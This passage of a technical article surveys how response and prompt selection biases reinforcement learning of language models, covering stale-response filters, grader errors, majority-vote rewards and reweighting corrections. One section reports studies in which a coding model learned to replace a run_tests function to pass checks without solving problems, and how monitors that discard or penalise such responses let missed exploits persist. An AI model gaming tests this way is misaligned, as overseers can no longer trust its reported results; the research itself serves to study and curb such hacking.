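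This works because the original policy improved as it generated the data. Imitating all of a policy's responses, including its failures, reproduces its success rate. Training always pulls toward the policy that generated the batch, so small deviations from it shrink. When applied to one fixed old batch, the method has no better policy to imitate. In the three-response example, it would end at the behaviour policy's probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, with an expected reward of 0.58.

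Experiments that changed the order of the batches support this explanation. When the model trained on the batches in reverse order, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, while it was imitating the latest responses. Accuracy then fell back to about 57% as the model reached the earliest responses. Random order gave results in between.

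If most of the benefit comes from late responses, the earlier ones may be unnecessary. Repeated training on only the last of 1,000 batches (4,096 responses) brought the 1.7-billion-parameter model within one point of the original run on mathematics and logic puzzles. About half of that batch was enough on MATH-500. One batch was not enough for a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, where the gap to the original run was 5.2 points with the last batch and 0.9 with the last 50 batches.

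This selection rule cannot reduce the computation needed for the original run, which must finish before its last batch exists, but it can reduce how many new responses must be generated to train a second model. Sheng and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the larger model's saved responses, and it did about as well on two mathematics benchmarks as when it learned from new responses by the larger model's final version. They conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better distribution of responses, and comparatively little into learning from it.

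### Larger models and other tasks

These experiments give no sign that the gains disappear as models grow, but they cover a narrow range of sizes, far below the largest current models. Pilot-Commit's savings with large groups were at least as large at 14 billion parameters as at 1.5 billion, and PODS gave the same speed-up at 3 and 7 billion on eight processors. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of model size, because Kim and colleagues used different training problems for the smallest model than for the others.

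The benefit of filtering and refilling probably depends more on prompt difficulty than on model size. In a group of eight responses, a prompt with a success rate of 0.9 gives identical rewards about 43% of the time, and one with a success rate of 0.95 about 66% of the time. On the same problems, a stronger model therefore produces more wasted groups, so filtering and refilling would avoid more waste. If engineers give the stronger model harder problems, the benefit may stay the same or shrink. Kim and colleagues gave their larger models harder problems because the original ones had become too easy.

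Longer responses make PODS less useful and POPO and Pilot-Commit more attractive. PODS helps when updates are the bottleneck, as in its single-processor tests, where a prompt and response were limited to 1,024 tokens in total. In long reasoning tasks, generation takes up most of each step, so discarding three quarters of the responses would waste most of the computation. POPO and Pilot-Commit reduce the amount of generation.

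There is little evidence from outside mathematics. POPO's results on puzzles and geometry and PODS's result on chemistry are encouraging, but all of these tasks end in a single answer that a program can check. Gholipour and colleagues found that only six of the 29 methods with a measured learning gain had been tested on interactive tasks, such as searching for information or using software tools. *Headroom-Drift Replay*, one of the six, was tested on agentic search.

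Interactive tasks often give partial credit, so two attempts at the same task seldom earn exactly the same reward. A filter for identical rewards would then remove almost nothing, even when the differences are too small to be useful. Maximum-variance selection would still work, but it would favour differences in whatever the partial credit measures. Attempts also differ in how long they take, because one may finish in a few steps while another waits for slow tools. Counting responses, as most of these studies do, would therefore no longer measure how much time a selection rule saves.

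## How can ad hoc selection bias the result, and can the bias be corrected?

A selection rule can raise the training reward while making the model worse at the intended task. This happens because of *selection bias*, which means that the retained responses no longer represent the distribution whose reward the engineer wants to maximise. Some selection bias is harmless. For example, with fresh responses and a right-or-wrong grader, dropping responses by correctness only changes how much each prompt counts. Selection bias does more damage when the criterion for keeping a response is also linked to something else, such as the prompt's difficulty, a response scoring well by luck, or a grader error.

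### Old responses and hard prompts

Suppose an engineer draws prompts from a distribution d(x) and keeps each prompt x with probability proportional to w(x). The model then trains on prompts in proportion to w(x)d(x). Gholipour and colleagues point out that this changes the objective unless the update accounts for w. The engineer often doesn't know w, because a rule that isn't based on difficulty can still remove hard prompts more often than easy ones.

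An age limit can bias the result because hard prompts tend to need long responses, which are already old when the generator finishes them. Suppose the model succeeds on 80% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, and the batch contains equal numbers of responses to each. The mean training reward is 0.5. If an age limit removes half of the responses to hard prompts, the mean rises to 0.6, although the model has not changed.

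Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found signs of selection bias while developing PACE, a method for asynchronous training. A response ages while the generator writes it and again while it waits in a queue for the trainer. When the queue grows beyond a target size, PACE discards some finished responses so that the others wait less. A simple version discards those with the greatest total age. Late in training on mathematics problems, this version had a higher training reward than synchronous training with otherwise identical settings. In a separate measurement on problems that the model solved with a code tool, groups of responses with lower accuracy tended to be older. These observations suggest that discarding the oldest responses made the training data easier.

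The table shows average accuracy on six sets of competition problems, at the checkpoint where each run did best.

| Training method | Mathematics, 8 billion parameters | Mathematics with a code tool, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, nothing discarded | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Discard by total age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Discard by adjusted age (full PACE) | 41.3% | 47.9% |

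On plain mathematics, discarding by total age led to a higher training reward than synchronous training but a score 1.9 points lower on new problems, as would be expected if the training data had become easier. With the code tool, where older groups did have lower accuracy, the same rule scored slightly higher than synchronous training. The evidence for the bias is therefore split between two settings, and neither shows the whole effect. The paper says only that easier data may partly explain the higher reward.

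The full method reduces the penalty for slow writing. When the generator receives new weights partway through a response, the system measures how much they change the log-probabilities of the tokens already written. If the change is small compared with other recent responses, PACE discounts most of the age gained during writing. For example, if two responses each age eight updates during writing and one in the queue, the default settings give an adjusted age of 1.03 to a response at the 20th percentile of change and 8.97 to one at the 80th. Time in the queue always counts in full because the measurement happens before the response is finished. This adjustment added 2.1 points in both settings. On plain mathematics, PACE matched synchronous training with 47% less processor time.

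### Rewarding luck

Suppose a model can give a safe answer that always scores 0.6, or take a gamble that scores 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's mean score is 0.4, so a model trained to maximise expected reward should learn the safe answer. The ordinary policy gradient favours the safe answer on average, because the losing gambles lower the gamble's total.

Now suppose the engineer keeps only the top-scoring response in each group of eight and trains the model to imitate it. If the model gambles half the time, each response has a 20% chance of being a winning gamble, so 83% of groups (1 − 0.8⁸) contain at least one. In those groups, the engineer keeps a winning gamble and discards every safe answer.

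The gamble becomes the model's most common choice even if it starts out rare. If each round of training copies the retained responses exactly, a model that gambles 1% of the time will gamble about 3% of the time after one round, then 10%, 27%, 60% and 89%. Over the five rounds, expected reward falls from 0.598 to 0.422, while the average score of the retained responses rises from about 0.61 to nearly 1.

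Selection by extremes has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a group of ten responses contains five safe answers, two winning gambles and three losing ones. If the maximum-variance rule of Xu and colleagues keeps four responses, it keeps two wins and two losses. All four are gambles, so they provide no evidence about whether gambling is better than playing safe.

Real graders can reward luck. A human rater may be inconsistent, or an agent's success may depend on a website that sometimes fails. Even a program that always gives the same text the same score can reward guessing, because some guesses are right.

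Keeping the top scorer would be reasonable if users also sampled eight responses and could recognise the best one. Eight gambles include at least one win 98% of the time, while eight safe answers never score above 0.6. Selecting this way optimises something close to the best score in eight attempts instead of the average score, so it is a mistake only if the engineer wanted a good average.

### When the grader makes mistakes

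A grader's errors distort training even without selection, but selection can concentrate training on those errors. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and also 5% of wrong ones. On a prompt the model solves half the time, about 5% of the accepted responses are wrong. On a prompt it solves 2% of the time, the grader accepts 2% of all responses correctly and another 4.9% by mistake, so 71% of the accepted responses are wrong.

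Many selection rules give extra weight to these prompts because successes on them are rare. For instance, dropping surplus failures and recomputing the mean gives the harder prompt in this example nearly four times the weight of the easier one when groups are large. This helps the model learn from scarce successes if the accepted responses are correct, but here it mostly teaches wrong answers.

Errors are harder to avoid when the model supplies its own rewards. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies training without answer keys, where the majority answer in a group is treated as correct. If the majority is wrong, training rewards that mistake and makes it more common, so the next majority is more likely to be wrong in the same way.

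The paper's method draws 16 responses per problem from two models and then selects among them. The next table compares selection rules on problems where the majority answer was wrong. The error rate is the average absolute difference between the reward a response received and the reward it should have received.

| Responses kept | Average number kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.0 | 65.5% |
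| Only those with the majority answer | 9.9 | 100% |
| Only those with other answers | 6.1 | 8.7% |
| Selection based on disagreement | 11.3 | 50.5% |

Keeping only the responses that match the majority answer favors confident answers, but when the majority is wrong, every retained response has the wrong reward. This does no direct harm if the baseline is the mean reward recomputed over the retained responses, because identical rewards then give no gradient. With the original mean or no baseline, the model learns to repeat the wrong answer.

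The low error rate in the third row is misleading for a similar reason. The responses in that row all receive a reward of 0, so with a recomputed mean they provide no learning signal either. When the majority is right, the same rule also removes every correct response. The disagreement-based rule is a compromise that keeps fewer majority responses when the models are less confident in that answer, and gives partial credit to less common answers.

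The type of error matters as well as the number. Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems and deliberately changed some of the correct rewards. At the same overall error rate, final accuracy was higher when more of the errors were correct answers marked wrong than when more were wrong answers marked correct. Marking a correct answer wrong weakens the training signal toward correct answers, but marking a wrong answer correct gives it a positive advantage. A filter that keeps only accepted responses therefore removes the correct answers marked wrong but keeps the more harmful errors, the wrong answers marked correct.

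### Discarding or penalising unwanted conduct

Engineers may also select responses by how the model obtained its reward. A coding model can sometimes pass a test by tampering with it instead of solving the problem. If a monitor flags such responses, the engineer can discard them or give them a lower reward. Discarded responses have no weight in the update, so they can't reinforce tampering, but they can't discourage it either.

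*Steering RL Training* (2025) compared the two approaches on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model wrote solutions to programming problems, and the system checked each one by calling a function named run_tests. A flaw let the model replace the real tests by defining its own run_tests function. In every run without a safeguard, the model learned to do this, typically within 80 to 100 steps. After training, these models exploited the flaw in about 79% of their responses.

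With a perfect monitor, penalising exploiting responses reduced the exploit rate to about 0%, and discarding them reduced it to 0.9%. Exploits persisted with discarding even though no exploiting response ever entered the update. Some of the remaining responses solved the problem correctly but also defined their own test function. The monitor did not flag these, so they earned full reward, and the habit of replacing the tests continued to spread.

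When a monitor is imperfect, the exploits it misses become more important. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains six exploits, one honest solution and nine failures. The exploits and the solution earn 1, the failures earn 0, and the monitor catches five of the six exploits. The table shows the sum of the advantages for each kind of response, with the mean reward of the remaining responses as the baseline.

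| Treatment of the five flagged responses | All exploits together | Honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.38 | +0.56 |
| Discard | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| Subtract 1 from the reward | +0.25 | +0.88 |
| Subtract 2 from the reward | −2.88 | +1.19 |

After discarding, the one missed exploit counts as much as the one honest solution. With a penalty of 1, the flagged exploits have below-average rewards, which offset most of the missed exploit's positive contribution. But the total is still positive, so the model would continue to learn the exploit, though more slowly. Only the larger penalty makes the total negative, so that the model learns to avoid the exploit.

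The experiments show the same pattern. Across all the monitors, the exploit rate ended above 20% in four of the runs that discarded responses and one of the runs that penalised them. *Steering RL Training* describes how a run can fail when the monitor flags too many responses. In one such run, discarding eventually removed more than half of the responses, leaving few others to balance the exploits the monitor missed.

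When the monitor flags an honest solution, discarding the solution wastes it, but penalising it teaches the model to avoid it. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. These comparisons used only three runs per setting, and results varied widely between runs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up with ten runs per setting, recommends discarding over penalising when the monitor reads the model's internal activations, but found no benefit from discarding when the monitor was another language model.

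Filtering may work better before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed exploiting examples from the supervised fine-tuning data. Exploits then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and performance on the real task kept improving. Penalties during reinforcement learning also preserved real performance, but with early filtering the model doesn't learn to exploit from its examples, so reinforcement learning has less of that behavior to amplify.

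### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

If selection is random and the engineer knows the probability that the rule keeps each response, the engineer can correct the bias by dividing each retained response's contribution to the update by that probability. Survey statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting and use it when they deliberately sample some groups more heavily than others.

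The earlier group of eight has two successes and six failures, with a mean reward of 0.25. Suppose the rule keeps both successes and two failures chosen at random. It always keeps the successes, so each has a weight of 1. It keeps each failure with probability 2/6, so each failure it keeps has a weight of 3. The table gives the coefficients, calculated with the original baseline and divided by eight.

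| | All eight responses | Two failures, weight 1 | Two failures, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each success | +0.094 | +0.094 | +0.094 |
| Each kept failure | −0.031 | −0.031 | −0.094 |
| All successes together | +0.188 | +0.188 | +0.188 |
| All failures together | −0.188 | −0.063 | −0.188 |

The rule keeps each failure with probability 1/3 and a kept failure has a coefficient of −0.094, so each failure's average coefficient is −0.031, the same as in the full group. The same argument works for any set of responses. Let cᵢ be response i's original coefficient and sᵢ the probability that the rule keeps it. Dividing the coefficient by sᵢ when the response is kept makes its average coefficient sᵢ · (cᵢ/sᵢ) = cᵢ, whatever its gradient.

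The calculation needs the original baseline of 0.25. The unweighted mean of the four retained responses is 0.5, and using it as the baseline while weighting each failure by 3 would give the failures three times the total weight of the successes. The weighted mean works here because two successes and two triple-weight failures average 0.25.

The correction makes the update noisier. Two failures now represent six, so if failures vary independently, the variance of their total contribution is three times as large as in the full group. The trainer still saves computation because it processes four responses instead of eight.

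With right-or-wrong rewards, recomputing the mean instead changes only how much the prompt counts. In the gambling example, however, the correction changes what the model learns. Suppose the rule keeps every response that scores 1 and a random 10% of the others. The retained gambles then average 0.4/0.46 ≈ 0.87, so gambling looks better than the safe answer, which scores 0.6. Weighting the randomly kept responses by 10 brings the gamble's average back to 0.4.

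This weighting restores the data as they were before selection. If those data came from an old policy, they still overrepresent the responses that policy was most likely to produce, so the update also needs importance weights. In the three-response example, if a filter keeps the best response half the time and always keeps the other two, a weight of 2 corrects for the filter. If the current policy is uniform, a weight of 3.33 corrects for the old policy, so each retained copy of the best response needs a combined weight of 6.67. Correcting only for the filter would restore the old policy's data, which led to the second-best response.

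Reweighting cannot correct for a response that the rule always drops. The response never appears in the update, and its selection probability is zero, so the weight formula would divide by zero. If a strict length limit removes the best response, as in case (d) of the three-response example, the resulting bias cannot be corrected from the retained data. Keeping 5% of the overlong responses and giving each a weight of 20 would make the correction possible, but any update that included one of them would change the model sharply.

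Rules that always keep the highest scores have the same problem within a group, because the grades fully determine which responses are kept. A response's chance of selection across all the groups that might have occurred may lie between zero and one, but calculating it requires knowing how often the policy produces each score. Random selection with unequal probabilities is easier to correct than a sharp cutoff, even if both favour the same responses.

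Prompt selection needs the same precautions. Gholipour and colleagues note that the probability of choosing a prompt usually depends on an estimate of the current success rate, so it changes as the model learns and is affected by errors in the estimate. They also warn that if a rule permanently drops a prompt, nobody can tell whether the model later forgets how to solve it. Some methods avoid this by regularly re-estimating the prompt's difficulty, or by giving it fewer attempts instead of none.

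There is a precedent for correcting such a bias only partly. Schaul and colleagues introduced prioritised experience replay in 2015 for agents that learned to play Atari games from stored experience. The agent replayed surprising experiences more often, meaning those where its prediction of future reward had been furthest from what it then observed. If N is the number of stored experiences and P(i) the probability of choosing experience i, each update received the weight

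wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β.

The correction ranges from none at β = 0 to complete at β = 1. Schaul and colleagues started β below 1 and raised it to 1 by the end of training, reasoning that bias matters most near convergence. They also divided the weights by the largest one so that no weight could enlarge an update.

Their agents learned to predict future rewards instead of following a policy gradient, but the same exponent can be used here. In the group of eight, β = 0.5 reduces each kept failure's weight from 3 to √3 ≈ 1.73. The failures' combined coefficient is then −0.108, compared with −0.063 without correction and −0.188 with full correction. If the original baseline is kept, a partial correction leaves a positive total, as in case (c).

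### Separating a real gain from an artefact

The most useful control is to drop the same number of responses at random, as Xu and colleagues did to test their maximum-variance rule. Gholipour and colleagues describe another example, in which ESPO's method of stopping unpromising responses early was compared with stopping responses at random.

PACE's experiments lack a random-discarding control, but one variant helps show why it matters. This variant sets the number of discarded responses the same way as the full method but ignores waiting time when choosing which ones to discard. On plain mathematics it scored 36.2%, no better than discarding nothing, so the choice of responses seems to matter there. With the code tool it scored 44.2%, recovering about 80% of the full method's gain over discarding nothing. Most of that gain might come from shortening the queue, regardless of which responses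 are discarded. Hardware could also explain the gain, since the variant used four processors to generate responses and the unfiltered run used two. Random discarding on the same hardware would help separate these explanations.

Engineers should also compare methods at several learning rates. Selection often changes both the size of the update and its noise, so a learning rate that suits the filtered run may be too high or too low for the unfiltered one. With a single rate, engineers can't tell whether a gain comes from better data or a better-chosen step size. They should match the amount of computation too, because two methods can reach the same accuracy after the same number of updates but use different amounts of computation.

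Training reward is a poor measure when the rule changes the training data. Accuracy on new problems is better, especially when reported separately for easy and hard problems, because average accuracy can rise even if accuracy on hard problems falls. PACE reports accuracy by competition, not by difficulty. Testing on the full range of prompts matters most when the rule has removed some of them from training.

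Single-attempt accuracy can also hide a loss of diversity, such as when a high baseline makes a model lose rare good responses. In Tan and colleagues' main experiment, rewarding the majority answer raised average single-attempt accuracy from 25.7% to 33.0%, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 54.8% to 47.1%. The model became more consistent, partly by losing alternatives that sometimes worked. Training with correct rewards raised both figures, to 38.9% and 55.5%.

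The system should log every response, including those it discards, with its prompt, reward, length, age, selection probability and whether it was kept. Engineers can use this log to check whether the rule removes hard prompts or long solutions more often than others. They need the selection probabilities to correct for random selection later. They can also exempt a small random sample from the filter to measure its mistakes. In ESPO, for example, 2.7% of the responses the rule stopped would have succeeded.

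Finally, a single run is weak evidence. *Steering RL Training* reports that conclusions from one run would often have been wrong, because some safeguards worked in one run and failed in another that differed only in its random seed.

### When some bias is worth accepting

Engineers can reasonably reply that an unbiased update is not always a good one. Full importance weights, for example, are unbiased but often too noisy to use. A slightly biased update that keeps training stable may produce a better policy. For an average over n independent groups, the expected squared error is

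bias² + variance/n,

where the variance is that of a single group. A small bias is worth accepting if it reduces the variance enough, especially when n is small. But more data reduces only the second term.

In the gambling example, suppose a group has four safe answers and four gambles. The gambles average higher than the safe answers only if at least three of them win, which happens 18% of the time. Gambling therefore looks better in some unfiltered groups, but the safe answers look better in most, and the errors average out. If the rule keeps only the top-scoring answer, it keeps a gamble 87% of the time, and using more groups only strengthens the wrong conclusion that gambling is better.

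Common implementations of policy-gradient methods have long had another bias. In many tasks, a reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so later rewards count less. The exact gradient also gives less weight to later decisions, but common implementations leave this weighting out. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2023) shows that the omission can lead to a worse policy.

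In one example, an agent must choose one action at the first step and a different action at the second. In the simplest case, it can't tell the two steps apart, so it must choose the first action with the same probability p both times. Its expected reward is γp(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, but the biased update settles at p = γ/(1 + γ). The harm from this bias depends on the task. With γ = 0.9, the agent still gets 99.7% of the best possible reward, but with γ = 0.1, it gets only 33%.

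In experiments on simulated robots, Pan and colleagues found that the plain biased update did much worse than the unbiased one. Small learning rates, optimisers such as Adam and a KL penalty reduced the harm. They may also make biased selection less damaging, but the experiments concerned how much each step of a task counts, not which responses enter the update.

Lower noise alone does not justify a filter, because filtering can also change the average direction of the update. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) trains models on several rewards at once, such as helpfulness and safety. The strict version of its filter drops any response that is above average on one reward and below average on another, because the two advantages partly cancel. The paper's analysis shows that the filtered update's signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of retained responses, but it doesn't compare the update's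 average direction before and after filtering.

The two directions can differ. Suppose one response has advantages of +2 for helpfulness and −0.5 for safety, for a total of +1.5, and another has +0.3 and +0.2, for a total of +0.5. The strict rule drops the first and keeps the second, although the first has the higher total, which is what the engineer chose to maximise. A gentler version divides the absolute value of the total by the sum of the absolute values of its parts, and keeps the response if this ratio is above a threshold. For the first response, the ratio is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Liu and colleagues report better results than GRPO on tool use and on combining helpfulness with safety, so the bias may be worthwhile in those tasks. It would be harder to justify in tasks where the best responses involve a trade-off between rewards.

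Accepting bias is easiest to justify when the rule only changes the balance between prompts, or when the unbiased alternative makes training collapse. Fresh data also help, because a response that the rule dropped from one batch can appear again in the next. Accepting bias is hard to justify when the data are fixed, the rule always removes the same kind of response, or the selection criterion is linked to the behaviour the engineer wants to change. In these cases, further training makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, and the retained data contain nothing that could correct it.
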